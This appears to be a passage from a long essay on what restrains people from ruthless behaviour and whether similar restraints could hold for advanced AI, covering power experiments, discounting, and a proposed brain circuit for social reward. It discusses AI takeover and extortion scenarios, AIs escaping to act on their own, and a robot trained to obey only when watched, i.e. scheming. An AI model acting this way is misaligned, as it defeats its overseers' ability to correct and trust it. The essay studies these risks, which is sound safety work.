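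Leaders decided how much money to pay themselves and their followers, who had no say. They could choose fair options or antisocial ones, in which every 5 units they gained cost the followers 6, so the group ended up poorer. In the first experiment, with 478 participants, leaders were more corrupt when they had more followers and when they had more options to choose from. The second tracked 240 participants over repeated decisions, and the leaders knew what the participants had said a responsible leader should do. Leaders who scored higher on a personality measure of honesty made fewer antisocial decisions at first, but their honesty did not protect them from the effect of power. Corruption was highest among leaders with both high power and high testosterone.

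This isn't a direct test of dependence. Followers could not retaliate against any of the leaders, including those with little power. If dependence were people's only restraint, all the leaders should have taken as much as they could. Having more options also gives a leader more ways to misbehave, so part of the effect may be due to opportunity.

Bendahan and colleagues explain their prediction with a model that includes a restraint inside the leader. A leader who takes x gets

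L + lx − c × (x − n)

where L is what the leader starts with, l is the gain from each unit taken, n is the most that the group's norm allows, and c is the discomfort of taking each unit beyond n. (The last term applies only when x is more than n.) The leader breaks the norm if l is more than c. They assume that c falls as power rises, because other studies suggest that powerful people feel less for those they affect. If l is 5 and power lowers c from 6 to 4, a leader who used to stop at the norm will take everything available. Power could therefore weaken conscience as well as remove the need for help, which would make human restraint less robust than it looks.

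A later experiment, described in the University of Melbourne's *Power corrupts because it inflates narcissism*, also assigned power. Researchers told all 206 participants that they had achieved the best leadership score, but made only half of them the "boss" of a group task, with control over their subordinates and the rewards. The researchers attribute the corrupting effect of power to increased narcissism. Noting that some people don't misuse power, they also looked at testosterone as one possible reason for the difference.

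### One king, two countries

Bosses in laboratory experiments have power over only a few dollars for an hour, but the political scientist Bruce Bueno de Mesquita compares two governments under one ruler, Leopold II. As king of Belgium from 1865, Leopold had to work with a parliament and an electorate, and during his reign the country restricted child labour and extended the vote to all adult men. From 1885 to 1908 he also personally owned the Congo Free State, where he needed little more than a small armed force and its officers. His agents there took hostages and killed or mutilated people to extract rubber and ivory. No reliable records show how many people died, but historians' estimates run into the millions.

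Bueno de Mesquita explains the contrast by the number of people whose support a ruler needs. A ruler who needs many supporters has to govern in a way that benefits many people, while one who needs only a few can pay them off and rob everyone else. In terms of the farmers' game, the Belgians could make life very unpleasant for Leopold by refusing to cooperate, but the Congolese could not.

It is rare in history to be able to compare the same ruler in two countries, but dependence was not the only difference between Belgium and the Congo. Leopold never visited the Congo, and racism probably made its people's suffering matter less to him. However, Mobutu Sese Seko, who was Congolese, later plundered the same country with the support of a small circle, so racism is unlikely to be the whole explanation. It is also unclear how much Leopold wanted the Belgian reforms. He may merely have been unable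 to stop them, in which case he was ruthless in both countries and his dependence on other people restrained him in Belgium.

Other rulers have behaved better than they had to. In *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives*, Byrnes imagines a pessimist who says that people start to behave badly when they have unchecked power over others. An optimist replies that Lee Kuan Yew, who led Singapore for about 30 years, "stayed pretty sane and humble". Lee is an imperfect example, because his government detained opponents without trial and he still depended on voters and foreign investors. George Washington may be a better one, since he gave up command of a victorious army in 1783.

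We can't estimate from history how common such people are, because rulers are not a random sample. Ruthlessness often helps people gain power, and someone who would have been a gentle dictator may never have wanted the job. An ordinary person with absolute power would therefore probably behave better than the historical record suggests. The experiments avoid this selection effect, but they involve much less power. Together, the history and the experiments suggest that dependence restrains many people, perhaps including some who would describe themselves as principled, and that others would be restrained without it.

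### Would trade and law restrain an AI?

Matthew Barnett, who writes about the economics of AI, thinks that incentives of this kind could restrain AIs too. He imagines an AI of roughly human ability that wants only to make paperclips. If it steals or commits fraud, it risks being shut down and making no more paperclips. If the law lets it own property and make contracts, it can earn money and buy wire to make more. Barnett argues that for most goals, apart from unusual ones such as stealing for its own sake, an AI in a well-designed legal system would do better by trading than by fighting. He cites the political scientist James Fearon, who argued in 1995 that because war destroys lives and resources, there is usually some bargain that both sides would prefer, and that rational states fight when something prevents them from reaching it.

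Barnett similarly thinks that people seldom put much effort into planning deceptions because such plans usually fail. When a deception starts to work, as cheating on schoolwork with ChatGPT did, it spreads until institutions adapt. He accepts that people come to see many of these rules as moral, but thinks the rules survive because they are useful.

In *Foom & Doom 2*, Byrnes calls it a misconception that an agent who benefits from cooperating in 95% of situations will also cooperate in the other 5%. Most people do tend to keep cooperating, which he attributes to their innate social drives. An agent without such drives would consider each situation separately. The kinds of situations in the 5% also matter more than their number. An AI could have an excellent record after 999 honest trades and still seize a power grid on the thousandth occasion.

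This doesn't fully answer Barnett, who wants to design laws that shrink the 5%. Byrnes replies that our laws depend on the people who enforce them. He estimates that about 99% of people, including most police officers, judges and soldiers, care about norms for their own sake and will punish the rest even when they lose something by it. If nearly everyone were ruthless, any enforcer could be bribed, and whole groups might switch sides together. Designing institutions for such a population would be much harder than adapting the ones we have.

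He also doubts that Fearon's argument is very reassuring. If an AI would profit from a pandemic and could start one secretly, both sides would technically prefer a bargain in which people pay the AI not to start it. But that is extortion, and another AI could make the same demand the next day. As AIs became stronger, people would have less to offer and would get worse bargains.

Barnett replies that as people lose influence, AIs will find it easier to harm them but will also have less reason to. He compares them to today's hunter-gatherers, who are no obstacle to anyone. He expects people to live comfortably on their property and public support, somewhat as pensioners do, while AIs do most of the work. AIs might also protect weaker agents because any of them could one day become weaker itself. But the comparison with hunter-gatherers seems to me to support the opposite view, since farmers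 and states took most of their land long before anyone regarded them as harmless.

*Are Intelligent Agents More Ethical?*, a reply to the economist Scott Sumner, puts the chance that the most powerful agents of the future will cooperate with each other above 90%, but considers it much less certain that they will cooperate with humans. It compares how AIs might treat us with how we treat chickens. Most people know about the ethical objections to factory farming, but cost seems to influence their behavior more than those objections do. An AI could likewise keep its promises to other AIs while breaking its promises to us.

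### Paying AIs that dislike risk

Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, published *Risk-Averse AIs* by William MacAskill and Elliott Thornley in 2026. The paper suggests training AIs to value each additional dollar less than the last, and then paying them for their work, so that cooperation stays attractive even to an AI with bad goals.

Without such training, the price could be absurd. An AI that values resources in proportion to their amount, and has a 50% chance of taking over the universe, would refuse any offer of less than half the universe. MacAskill and Thornley want AIs to value wealth roughly according to

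u(w) = 1 − e^(−0.01w)

where w is wealth in dollars and u is how much the AI values it. On this scale $100 is worth 0.63, $394 is worth 0.98, and the entire universe is worth 1. Rebelling with a 50% chance of success is worth 0.5 × 1 = 0.5. If the AI thinks there is only a 51% chance that people will keep their promise to pay it $394, cooperating is worth 0.51 × 0.98, which is just over 0.5. The AI prefers the $394. Spread over time, this comes to about 10 cents a day.

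They add that dislike of risk is plausibly a large part of why people rarely try to take over the world. This seems right about coups, where failure usually means prison or death. It doesn't explain why people return lost wallets, since there is very little risk in either keeping or returning one.

The deal works only if the AI thinks people are more likely to pay than its rebellion is to succeed. Suppose the AI is 99% sure of being paid. If its rebellion has a 90% chance of success, the necessary payment is about $240. At 98% it is about $460, which is still trivial. At 99% no payment is large enough. The size of the payment gives almost no warning before the deal collapses, much as the farmers' arrangement failed once P reached 3.

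Forethought accepts that the deal would not hold for an AI that was nearly certain of winning. It hopes that less powerful AIs would come first, and that people could pay them to reveal their real goals and help make later ones safe. The training also has to work. Nobody can safely give an AI a real chance to take over the world as a test, so developers would have to train it on small gambles and hope that its caution extended to enormous ones. In early experiments with language models, caution learned at low stakes carried over substantially, but imperfectly, to astronomically high ones.

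Byrnes raised a different objection in an exchange with a reader who favours the proposal. Suppose a company asks its risk-averse superintelligence how to stop a rival's dangerous AI from destroying everyone. The superintelligence could give honest advice, which people might reject, or pleasing advice that wouldn't work. It could also escape and deal with the threat itself. MacAskill and Thornley argue that a risk-averse AI would not seize control merely to prevent a disaster, because a modest payment it could spend before the disaster would be worth almost as much to it. Byrnes answers that an AI that would accept a higher risk of disaster for a quick payment also has a reason to give whatever advice gets it paid.

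The reader suggested letting such an AI act without human approval, so that good plans would not have to please anyone. Byrnes replied that the AI could then earn its own income or take what it wanted, and would not need our offers. The reader answered that an AI with this utility function doesn't become more willing to gamble as it gets richer, and that if it controlled the account that paid it, it would always be at least as sure of payment as of a successful rebellion.

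The point about wealth is mathematically correct, but it concerns gambles, and an AI that can take something without risk isn't gambling. An AI that pays itself may well have no reason to rebel, but it also no longer depends on anyone, so its other goals would determine how it treats people. The proposal looks most useful for AIs that are strong enough to be dangerous but could still fail if they rebelled.

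### An agent that can do without people

Dependence would restrain a brain-like AGI at first, but probably not for long once it could do all the work that people do. A new AGI would need people to supply electricity, make chips, repair machines and pay for all of it, so even a completely ruthless one would have reason to be a reliable employee. Each job that AIs and robots took over would raise P, as the combine harvester did for Marta.

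According to the economic principle of comparative advantage, trade benefits both sides even when one is better at everything, because the stronger side can concentrate on what it does best. This means only that both sides do better than if they left each other alone. The stronger side might gain even more by taking the other's land and power stations, and the weaker side might get a poor price for what it sells. For example, if running another copy of an AI costs a dollar a day and the copy can do a person's job, nobody has to pay the person more than about a dollar a day to do it.

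Copying also removes the need for other people to enforce orders, which no human ruler has escaped. Leopold needed officers in the Congo, and every dictator needs guards who might turn on him. An AI could staff its police force with copies of itself. The copies might not be perfectly loyal, and Forethought considers both copies that care about each other's resources as much as their own and copies that don't care at all. But copies with the same goal, such as making more paperclips in the world, would have little to quarrel about. Threatening to shut down one copy would also deter it less than the threat of prison deters a person, as long as the others kept working towards the goal.

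Copying could make reputation a stronger or weaker deterrent. If people knew that a thousand agents were copies of one AI, all of them could lose their customers after a single betrayal, which would be a stronger deterrent than any individual human faces. If the copies could pass as unrelated agents, each could start without the others' bad reputation. Either way, reputation stops mattering when the AI no longer needs the customers.

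Developers could try to keep an AI dependent on people by controlling its electricity, chips and money. They would have to maintain that control even though competitors could earn more by letting their AIs act freely, and the AI itself would benefit from finding other suppliers. Foresight makes this harder, because cooperation can weaken before the dependence ends. If Marta knows that her combine harvester will arrive in three years, she has less to lose by letting Tom down now, and if Tom knows it too, he has less reason to trust her until then.

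## Short planning horizons: do people simply not look far enough ahead?

Marta can take advantage of her future combine harvester only if she thinks three years ahead. Many profitable betrayals need even more foresight. An embezzler, for example, may have to work for years before anyone trusts them with the accounts. Perhaps most people would be ruthless if they looked further ahead.

Being short-sighted could mean three different things. People may care less about rewards that are far away, which economists call discounting. They may work out only the first few steps of a plan, which is a small planning depth. Or they may be able to look far ahead but refuse to consider plans that seem odd. A clerk who could slowly defraud her employer over 15 years might hold back for any of these reasons. If she discounts heavily, she considers the fraud and decides that the money is too far off. If her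 planning depth is small, she never works out how the fraud would end. If she avoids odd plans, she dismisses the idea at once, even though she is patiently paying off a 25-year mortgage.

### Discounting over 15 years

Let δ again be the weight a person gives to next year compared with this year. A reward of X that arrives in t years has a present value of

X × δᵗ

Suppose the fraud would involve effort and risk equivalent to losing 25 now, and would pay the clerk 100 in 15 years. If δ is 0.90, the payment has a present value of 100 × 0.90¹⁵, or about 21, so she refuses. If δ is 0.95, the present value is about 46, so she goes ahead. She commits the fraud whenever δ is above about 0.912.

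*The globalizability of temporal discounting* (Ruggeri, Panin and colleagues, 2022) measured the patience of 13,629 people in 61 countries by giving them a series of choices about money. The first was between about 10% of their country's average monthly household income immediately and 10% more than that amount in a year. Americans chose between $500 immediately and $550 in a year. If they took the $500, the later offer rose to $600 and then to $750. If they chose to wait, it fell to $510 and then to $505. Other questions covered larger sums and payments that people had to make. On a scale from 0 (most patient) to 19 (least patient), the average score was 10.3. National averages ranged from 7.1 in Japan to 14.1 in Argentina, but scores varied much more within countries than between them.

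Someone who prefers $500 now to $550 in a year has a δ below 500/550, or about 0.909, just low enough that they would refuse the fraud. Someone who prefers $500 now even to $750 in a year has a δ below 0.67 and values the 100 at less than 0.25. Discounting this steep would rule out almost any long scheme.

However, people may be more patient about the distant future than their answers about one year suggest. Some participants preferred $500 now to $550 in a year, but also preferred $550 in two years to $500 in one. They discounted the first year heavily and the second year less. Psychologists often describe this pattern with a different formula:

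V = A/(1 + kD)

Here A is the amount, D is the delay in years and k measures impatience. A person who finds $500 now and $550 in a year equally good has a k of 0.1. To this person, the proceeds of the fraud are worth 100/2.5 = 40, so the fraud is worth committing. If the same person discounted every year at the same rate, the proceeds would be worth only 24. Finding $500 now and $550 in a year equally good is consistent with both ways of discounting.

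The money in these questions was hypothetical, although Ruggeri and colleagues cite evidence that people choose similarly when it is real. Taking the $500 can be sensible if prices are rising or the later payment might never come, and people discounted later payments much more steeply in countries with extreme inflation. In a pilot study in the United States, Australia and Canada, more people chose the early payment than the later one when the sum was small, but the split was nearly even when the sum was ten times larger. People may therefore be more willing to wait for the proceeds of a large fraud than for $50.

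### How many steps ahead people search

*Expertise increases planning depth in human gameplay* (van Opheusden, Kuperwajs and colleagues, 2023) measured planning depth with a variant of tic-tac-toe. Two players take turns placing pieces on a 4-by-9 board, and the first to get four in a row wins. The researchers couldn't observe planning directly, so they wrote a program that scores positions by simple patterns, searches possible continuations and sometimes overlooks something. They then adjusted its settings to match each person's moves. The program also predicted, though imperfectly, how long people thought and where they looked.

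The best match came from a search about four to six moves deep, counting both players' moves. Among 30 people who practised over five sessions, depth increased by about one move. It also increased with experience among 1,000 users of a phone version. Players searched less deeply when they had 5 seconds per move than when they had 20.

These figures may be too high. Players said they looked less far ahead, and the estimate falls if the program stops searching once further search is unlikely to change its decision. Van Opheusden and colleagues also think people plan the first few moves in detail and later ones loosely.

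Someone who plans only five steps ahead can still plan for many years if the steps are large. The clerk could plan to get a promotion, win the owner's trust, invent a supplier, approve its invoices and leave the country, without planning each day at work in between. Similarly, a player doesn't need to follow each line to the end of the game, because a position can look promising in itself. A small planning depth probably makes long schemes go wrong more often, but it doesn't make them impossible.

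### Impatience and quick crimes

Short planning horizons could explain why few people attempt long frauds, but not why people are honest when cheating pays immediately. Someone who cared only about today would have taken the money in both studies, since the students in Zurich could claim five francs on the spot and the employees could empty the wallet as soon as the stranger left.

Impatience can even encourage crime, because the gain usually comes before the punishment. If the clerk could also steal something worth 10 now, with an expected penalty of 15 in five years, enough impatience could make the theft seem worthwhile.

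| δ | Fraud: pay 25 now, gain 100 in 15 years | Theft: gain 10 now, lose 15 in 5 years |
|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | −4.4, so she refuses | +1.1, so she steals |
| 0.95 | +21.3, so she goes ahead | −1.6, so she refuses |

Impatience also weakens the restraint that comes from needing other people. With the original payoffs, Marta stops helping Tom if her δ falls below 0.5. A ruthless person with a δ between 0.5 and 0.91 would help with the harvest and refuse the fraud, so short horizons and dependence could together restrain moderately patient people. But such a person would still take any quick gain that nobody could trace.

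Research on offenders mostly links crime with impatience, though the link is weak. Sebalo, Darashkevich and colleagues reviewed 25 studies in *Value preference in forensic population* (2025) and concluded that discounting future rewards is associated with offending in general but only tenuously with violence. One of the studies followed 411 males in the Cambridge Study in Delinquent Development. At 18 they said whether they would rather have £10 now or £20 in a year, and at 32 and 48 they answered similar questions. Those who preferred the immediate money had more convictions, even after the researchers allowed for other known risk factors. A Chinese comparison of 518 offenders with 636 other people also found a link.

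*The Predictive Value of Impulsivity and Risk-Taking Measures for Substance Use*, however, found that discounting did not predict crime among male offenders with substance dependence. It also cites work by Nagin and Pogarsky in which steep discounting was associated with property crime but not violent crime. It is also unclear which causes which. In one study that Sebalo and colleagues describe, people who discounted more reported more property crime a year later, but not two years later. Violent behaviour instead predicted greater impatience the following year.

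Some experimental evidence suggests that patience makes people more honest. In *Episodic Future Thinking about the Ideal Self Induces Lower Discounting*, people who imagined their ideal future selves discounted future rewards less and were less inclined to cheat. The exercise may have reduced cheating by making them more patient, but it may also have reminded them that they wanted to be honest.

If short planning horizons kept people from being ruthless, we would expect patient people to commit more crimes. The evidence tends to suggest that they commit fewer, although patient criminals may also be better at avoiding conviction. But patience doesn't make people kind. Sebalo and colleagues cite an American study in which people with aggressive or sadistic traits were more willing to wait in order to inflict greater harm. Some prisoners with psychopathy also waited longer for rewards than other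 prisoners.

### Becoming a doctor and saving for a car

People often do pursue distant goals. In *6 reasons why “alignment-is-hard” discourse seems alien to human intuitions, and vice-versa*, Byrnes gives the example of an 18-year-old who plans to be a doctor in 15 years and signs up for a chemistry class. He argues that the discount factor is irrelevant because the student has never been a doctor, so she can't have learned from the rewards of being one. Something has to make the chemistry class attractive today, and he thinks it is almost always Approval Reward, the pleasure we get from believing that people we like or admire think well of us, or would if they knew what we're doing.

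Byrnes explains saving in the same way. He thinks someone who puts money aside to buy a car in three months already feels proud of the plan, and probably tells friends how it is going or imagines telling them. From the start, this pride outweighs the unpleasantness of saving, which the saver seems to accept only for a later reward.

On this account, people can follow long plans, but they mostly follow plans that others would admire. A clerk in the first year of a 15-year fraud has nothing to be proud of. Byrnes adds that people are so used to this pattern that they distrust any long plan that brings no approval. One of his examples is earning to give, which means taking a highly paid job to donate much of the salary. He says people who first hear of it tend to assume the donor really wants the money and status. Earning to give has become more common in the past decade, which he attributes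 to the growth of a community that admires it.

If Byrnes is right, people's reluctance to consider odd plans comes from a social drive and has little to do with how far ahead they look. The reluctance should fade when a person's friends approve of the plan. This drive would not always make people behave better, since a clerk whose friends were all swindlers might be proud of her fraud.

Byrnes seems to go too far in calling the discount factor irrelevant. The student can't have learned from a reward she has never received, but she can use her model of the world to imagine a medical career and compare it with what it would take to get there. How heavily she discounts will affect that comparison, just as it affected the choices Ruggeri and colleagues studied, which were about money nobody had yet received.

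Picturing herself treating patients may appeal to her enough now to motivate her without any pride, whoever else admires the scene. In a study of 35 people with a substance use disorder, 19 of whom had been in prison, imagining themselves in the future led them to discount future rewards less. She may also rely on self-control, the ability to resist an immediate temptation for the sake of a plan. One well-known theory in criminology treats a lack of self-control as the main cause of crime. Other people's behaviour also matters. After 40 male prisoners watched someone choose larger, later rewards, they chose such rewards more often themselves for up to a month. That fits Byrnes's account, but the prisoners may simply have learned that waiting was worthwhile.

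These explanations are hard to separate because the scene the student imagines may include her proud parents. Secret plans would be a better test, as when some people save for years to leave a family that would condemn them for going. Byrnes could answer that they imagine the approval of friends they hope to make later, but his claim becomes hard to disprove if imagined approval can come from anyone.

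Pride draws people to plans that others admire, but imagination and self-control would help a swindler as much as a medical student. If most long plans depend mainly on those two abilities, something else must explain why so few people use them to exploit others.

### Would smarter people be more ruthless?

A related view is that people aren't smart or reflective enough to be ruthless. If they thought harder, they would notice that being kind and honest often gets in the way of their goals, and would stop. Byrnes rejects this view, but some evidence supports it. Board-game players search more deeply with practice, and the Zurich students lied more on their second visit, perhaps because they had realised they could.

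The weakness of this view is that better planning changes how people pursue their goals but need not change the goals themselves. In the formula for consequentialist planning, a smarter person has more accurate probabilities P and considers more plans, but the values V can stay the same. If a woman cares about her brother, more thought will help her find better ways to look after him. It might also lead her to drop a rule she followed only out of confusion or habit. But to become ruthless, she would also have to stop caring about him, and it isn't clear why intelligence would cause that.

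Byrnes thinks reflection usually pushes people towards the desires they are proud of. Someone may want candy and wish they didn't, or hate homework and wish they liked it. He believes such wishes come mostly from Approval Reward, since the desires people endorse are roughly the ones that would impress their friends and idols. When people reflect, they look for ways to act on those desires over competing ones, such as keeping candy out of the house. Reflection doesn't always improve behaviour, because clever people can also think of better excuses.

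He expects an AGI without such a reward to have no similar conflict between what it wants and what it wishes it wanted. Reflection would mainly make it better at getting what it already wanted. If so, greater intelligence could make a ruthless machine more dangerous without making a decent person any less decent.

### Machines built for long tasks

Developers could give a brain-like AGI short horizons too. They choose γ, the number that sets how much weight future rewards get, so they could build an AGI that gave almost no weight to anything more than an hour away. It would have little reason to spend years secretly gaining power. But it could still lie or steal for a quick gain, and if it thought much faster than people do, an hour might be long enough for a scheme that would take a person months.

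A low γ might not keep the machine's horizon short. If Byrnes is right about the medical student, the idea of a distant goal can feel rewarding to her today and keep her working for 15 years. A machine that liked the idea of a finished factory might similarly work towards it for years.

Developers also have a commercial reason to avoid short horizons, because customers will pay for AI that can complete long tasks. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, tracks this ability in today's language models using a measure called the 50% time horizon. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines this as the time a human expert takes on tasks that the model is predicted to complete half the time. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, gave a figure of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 in March, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. By May,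 METR was warning that its tasks could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours.

METR published its next update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), on November 20. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that recent models such as GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week. The length of task that models can finish is doubling about every 3.6 months. At that rate, it would reach a year of human work in less than two years.

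The trend in AI time horizons is more certain than the individual estimates. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, reanalysed METR's data and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. But a systematic error in the human completion times could move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 either way, so a 40-hour estimate could really be anywhere from about 17 to 92 hours.

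Performance on real work is also less impressive. Naam (*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, 2026) compared extrapolations of METR's chart with the companies' own data on the length of tasks their AIs complete 80% of the time. The extrapolated lengths were 33 times OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times Google's. Models are weaker where success is a matter of judgment. When METR asked them to design new AI evaluations, its staff considered none of the results useful (Newsroom America, *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks*, 2026).

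METR's time horizons measure how difficult a task is, not how much an AI cares about the distant future, and a model may finish a week's worth of human work in much less than a week. These are also language models, not brain-like AGIs, but they show what developers are trying to build. An AGI that could found a company and run it for years would have to choose actions for their effects years later, so a developer who prevented this would give up much of what makes AGI valuable.

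Like the boat-racing program, a machine might also lack people's reluctance to consider odd plans. If that reluctance comes from wanting approval, an AGI without that motive would compare a chemistry class and a 15-year fraud only by what each was likely to achieve.

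## Innate social drives: how caring and pride could be built into reward

People may avoid 15-year frauds because nobody they admire would approve, but that doesn't explain why they want approval at all. One answer is that evolution built this desire into the brain's reward function as an innate social drive. Such a drive could make a friend's happiness rewarding, much as food is.

Genes can make sugar rewarding fairly simply, because nerves connect sugar receptors on the tongue to the brainstem, but no receptor responds to a friend's sadness. Suppose Nadia hears that her friend Sam has failed his exams. Her knowledge of Sam, exams and failure consists of patterns in her cortex that formed as she learned about the world. The same thought would be a different pattern in someone else's brain, and Nadia got her genes long before she met Sam, so they couldn't have specified her pattern in advance.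 Yet for Sam's sadness to make her feel bad, something has to connect that pattern to reward.

*Neuroscience of human social instincts* (Byrnes, 2024) compares the knowledge in the cortex to a huge table of unlabeled entries, such as "pattern 387294 implies pattern 579823". The steering subsystem somehow has to react to the right entries, which is a version of the symbol grounding problem. Byrnes had been stuck on this problem since 2019, and he posted the latest version of his answer as a preprint in May 2026.

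### Byrnes's proposed circuit

Byrnes thinks the circuit starts with crude inborn detectors in the brainstem that respond to faces, voices, touch and the way people walk. They needn't be accurate. A detector for two dark blobs above a third would pick out most faces, but also some electrical sockets. Newborns turn to follow face-like patterns before they have had much chance to learn what a face is. When a detector responds, it turns on a signal in the steering subsystem that amounts to "I'm thinking of a person".

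Learning then extends this signal to people who aren't there. A predictor in the learning subsystem learns which thoughts tend to be active when the detectors respond, and starts to turn on the signal when similar thoughts come up. The signal can therefore come on when Nadia reads a message from Sam, even though she can't see or hear him.

Nadia then briefly echoes what Sam feels. She has another predictor, which has learned from her own life which thoughts go with feeling bad. Normally, attention to her own body keeps her idea of how she feels accurate. Byrnes proposes that when the person signal comes on, this attention lapses for a fraction of a second. Any thoughts about feelings at that moment are then about Sam. They resemble Nadia's thoughts about her own sadness, so the predictor responds to them. The steering subsystem now receives "I'm thinking of a person" and "this feels bad"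 together, and the combination means that the other person seems to feel bad, even though no gene specifies Sam or exams.

The predictor must not learn while Nadia is thinking about Sam's failure. His failure doesn't hurt her directly, so if the predictor did learn then, each response would count as a false alarm, and it would gradually stop responding to him. Byrnes therefore suggests that it learns only while she is attending to her own body.

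Two settings determine what happens next. One is whether Nadia's brain treats Sam as a friend or an enemy. A friend's sadness is unpleasant to her, while an enemy's is pleasant. The other is arousal, the burst of alertness that comes with noticing something important. Arousal multiplies the effect, which is why a boss's frown can upset us more than a neighbour's even if we like them equally. Put as arithmetic:

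social reward = friend setting × arousal × how good the other person seems to feel

The numbers in this table are invented. The friend setting runs from −1 to 1, arousal from 0 to 1, and the other person's apparent feeling from −10 to 10.

| Who is sad | Friend setting | Arousal | Seems to feel | Nadia's reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sam, a close friend | 1 | 0.8 | −5 | −4 |
| A neighbour she likes | 0.5 | 0.2 | −5 | −0.5 |
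| A stranger in the news | 0.5 | 0.02 | −5 | −0.05 |
| A rival she hates | −1 | 0.8 | −5 | +4 |

### Four kinds of social reward

It also matters whether the other person is thinking about Nadia. In *Social drives 1* (2025), Byrnes divides the circuit's rewards into four kinds, based on this distinction and the friend-or-enemy setting.

| | The other person isn't thinking about Nadia | The other person is thinking about Nadia |
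|---|---|---|
| Friend | Sympathy Reward: she wants her friends to be happy | Approval Reward: she wants her friends to think well of her |
| Enemy | Schadenfreude Reward: she wants her enemies to suffer | Provocation Reward: she wants to pick fights with them |

People get positive Sympathy Reward when they believe someone they like feels good, and negative Sympathy Reward when that person seems to feel bad. Byrnes thinks Approval Reward is the motive behind the medical student's 15-year plan.

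Byrnes thinks the same circuit also produces the desire for approval, with no extra machinery. The inborn detectors respond most strongly when someone looks Nadia in the eye or says hello to her, and that person is nearly always thinking about her at that moment. If they seem pleased, they are probably pleased with her. After thousands of such moments, she wants people to be happy and also to be pleased with her.

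The balance between caring and pride can differ from person to person. Byrnes imagines a woman who hardly reacts to people in the corner of her eye but reacts strongly when someone looks straight at her. He expects her to care more about being admired than about other people's suffering. He guesses that many autistic people show the opposite pattern because they find eye contact overwhelming and avoid it.

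He used to think we most want approval from the people we most admire. He now thinks how much we want someone's approval depends more on how much seems to be at stake when we deal with them. His nine-year-old son was desperate to impress his parents, but didn't care what a four-year-old who idolised him thought.

### Reward that responds to thoughts

Genes could make the sight of a spider unpleasant by means of a crude detector for things that scuttle. But a spider that has run behind the sofa no longer triggers the detector, even though it is still worth avoiding. If only the sight of a spider brought a penalty, people would learn to deal with spiders by closing their eyes. Instead, many people feel worse when they lose sight of one. Byrnes explains this by proposing that a learned predictor feeds into the reward function, so that merely believing a spider is nearby brings a real penalty.

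The same arrangement would let Nadia feel bad about Sam when he is a thousand miles away. It would also let her enjoy a compliment an hour late, when she works out what a puzzling remark meant and only her thoughts have changed.

A behaviourist reward function can't do this, because it depends only on outward actions and events. Take the robot whose owner secretly rewards it for obeying rules. Suppose it obeys them in 100 rooms and the owner sees it in 30. Obedience brings reward in those 30 rooms and nothing in the other 70, so a robot that can tell when its owner is looking learns to be seen obeying. (The owner presses the reward button secretly because a robot that knew about the button might come to want it pressed, and eventually grab it.)

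Catching the robot more often would not necessarily change what it wants. In *“Behaviorist” RL reward functions lead to scheming* (2025), Byrnes compares such a machine to a prisoner who has tried to escape several times and been punished each time. If a riot leaves the front door open and no guards alive, he will leave, because the punishments taught him which escapes fail but didn't stop him from wanting to get out. The comparison is slightly off, since the prisoner wanted his freedom before he met a guard, while a robot's wants come from its training. It fits best if the robot has already gained something from breaking rules unseen, which Byrnes thinks is almost unavoidable because no supervisor catches everything.

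A reward function can respond to an agent's thoughts without making the agent kind. For example, some machine learning systems already use curiosity rewards, which depend on how new or surprising something is to the agent. Byrnes thinks curiosity makes an AI harder to keep safe.

### Pride with nobody watching

If beliefs about other people can bring reward, imagining their reactions probably can too. If Nadia picks up a stranger's litter while alone on a beach, she may briefly picture how Sam would react if he saw her, and feel a faint version of the pleasure his real approval would bring. Byrnes thinks we often call this pride, and that most people reward themselves this way all day long, perhaps 10,000 times, though that number is a guess. He adds that people may not notice they are imagining an audience. When someone he respects compliments one of his essays, he feels an urge to reread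 it, and he only recently realised that he was picturing that person enjoying each paragraph.

Pride could explain why people often feel better after helping someone than they would have if nobody had needed help. Sympathy Reward alone would bring only relief, as when a headache stops.

It could also make a lie unpleasant even if nobody will discover it. As Nadia considers the lie, she imagines Sam's contempt, and the plan starts to feel bad before she has done anything. Being sure that Sam will never know doesn't immediately remove this feeling. Byrnes compares it to sitting on a sealed box with a big spider inside, where you can feel uneasy even though you are certain the spider can't get out. It is less clear how long the uneasiness would last in someone who got away with one lie after another.

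The same habit of imagining an audience could explain how Approval Reward produces desires about one's own desires. Suppose Nadia likes both reading in bed and walking alone. When she thinks of herself as a reader, she partly sees herself as others would, so their approval affects how the thought feels. If her friends admire walkers and laugh at readers, she will wish she liked walking more and call her reading a bad habit. If her friends are scholars, she might instead wish she were less drawn to walking.

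Without Approval Reward, an agent would mostly want to have the desires it already has. Wanting something makes an agent more likely to get it, so an agent that wants money also has a reason to keep wanting money. In *6 reasons why “alignment-is-hard” discourse seems alien to human intuitions, and vice-versa*, Byrnes points out that a desire can have other effects if somebody can read the agent's mind, or if the agent's reward function responds to its thoughts. He thinks human brains mostly work in the second way. Our reward function can react as if our friends could see what we want, even though they can't.

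Much then depends on whose approval a person imagines. One reader of that essay described replacing the imagined judge with an invented character and then feeling proud of selfish acts, a pride they had almost never felt before. The reader also reported being hardly affected by the deaths of loved ones since then. This anecdote is weak evidence, but it fits the idea that Approval Reward restrains people only if they imagine a decent audience.

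### Evidence from mice, rats, voles and people

There is good evidence that genes set some social drives. In *A hypothalamic circuit underlying the dynamic control of social homeostasis*, Liu, Rahman and colleagues (2025) found two connected groups of neurons in the mouse hypothalamus that regulate the need for company. "Isolation neurons" are active while a mouse is alone and fall silent when it rejoins other mice. "Reunion neurons" become active when the mice meet again, partly in response to gentle touch, and inhibit the isolation neurons. In The Transmitter's *Soft touch quells loneliness in mice*, Catherine Dulac, who led the study, compared the circuit to the one for hunger, which also tracks how much the animal needs.

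When the researchers used light to activate the isolation neurons in mice that already had plenty of company, the mice sought more of it. The mice also avoided the place where the neurons had been activated, so the signal seems to be unpleasant. Blocking the neurons made isolated mice less eager for company. In a 2023 preprint of the study, the team compared six strains of mice after up to five days alone. One strain became far more sociable, while two hardly changed, which suggests genes affect how strong the need for company is.

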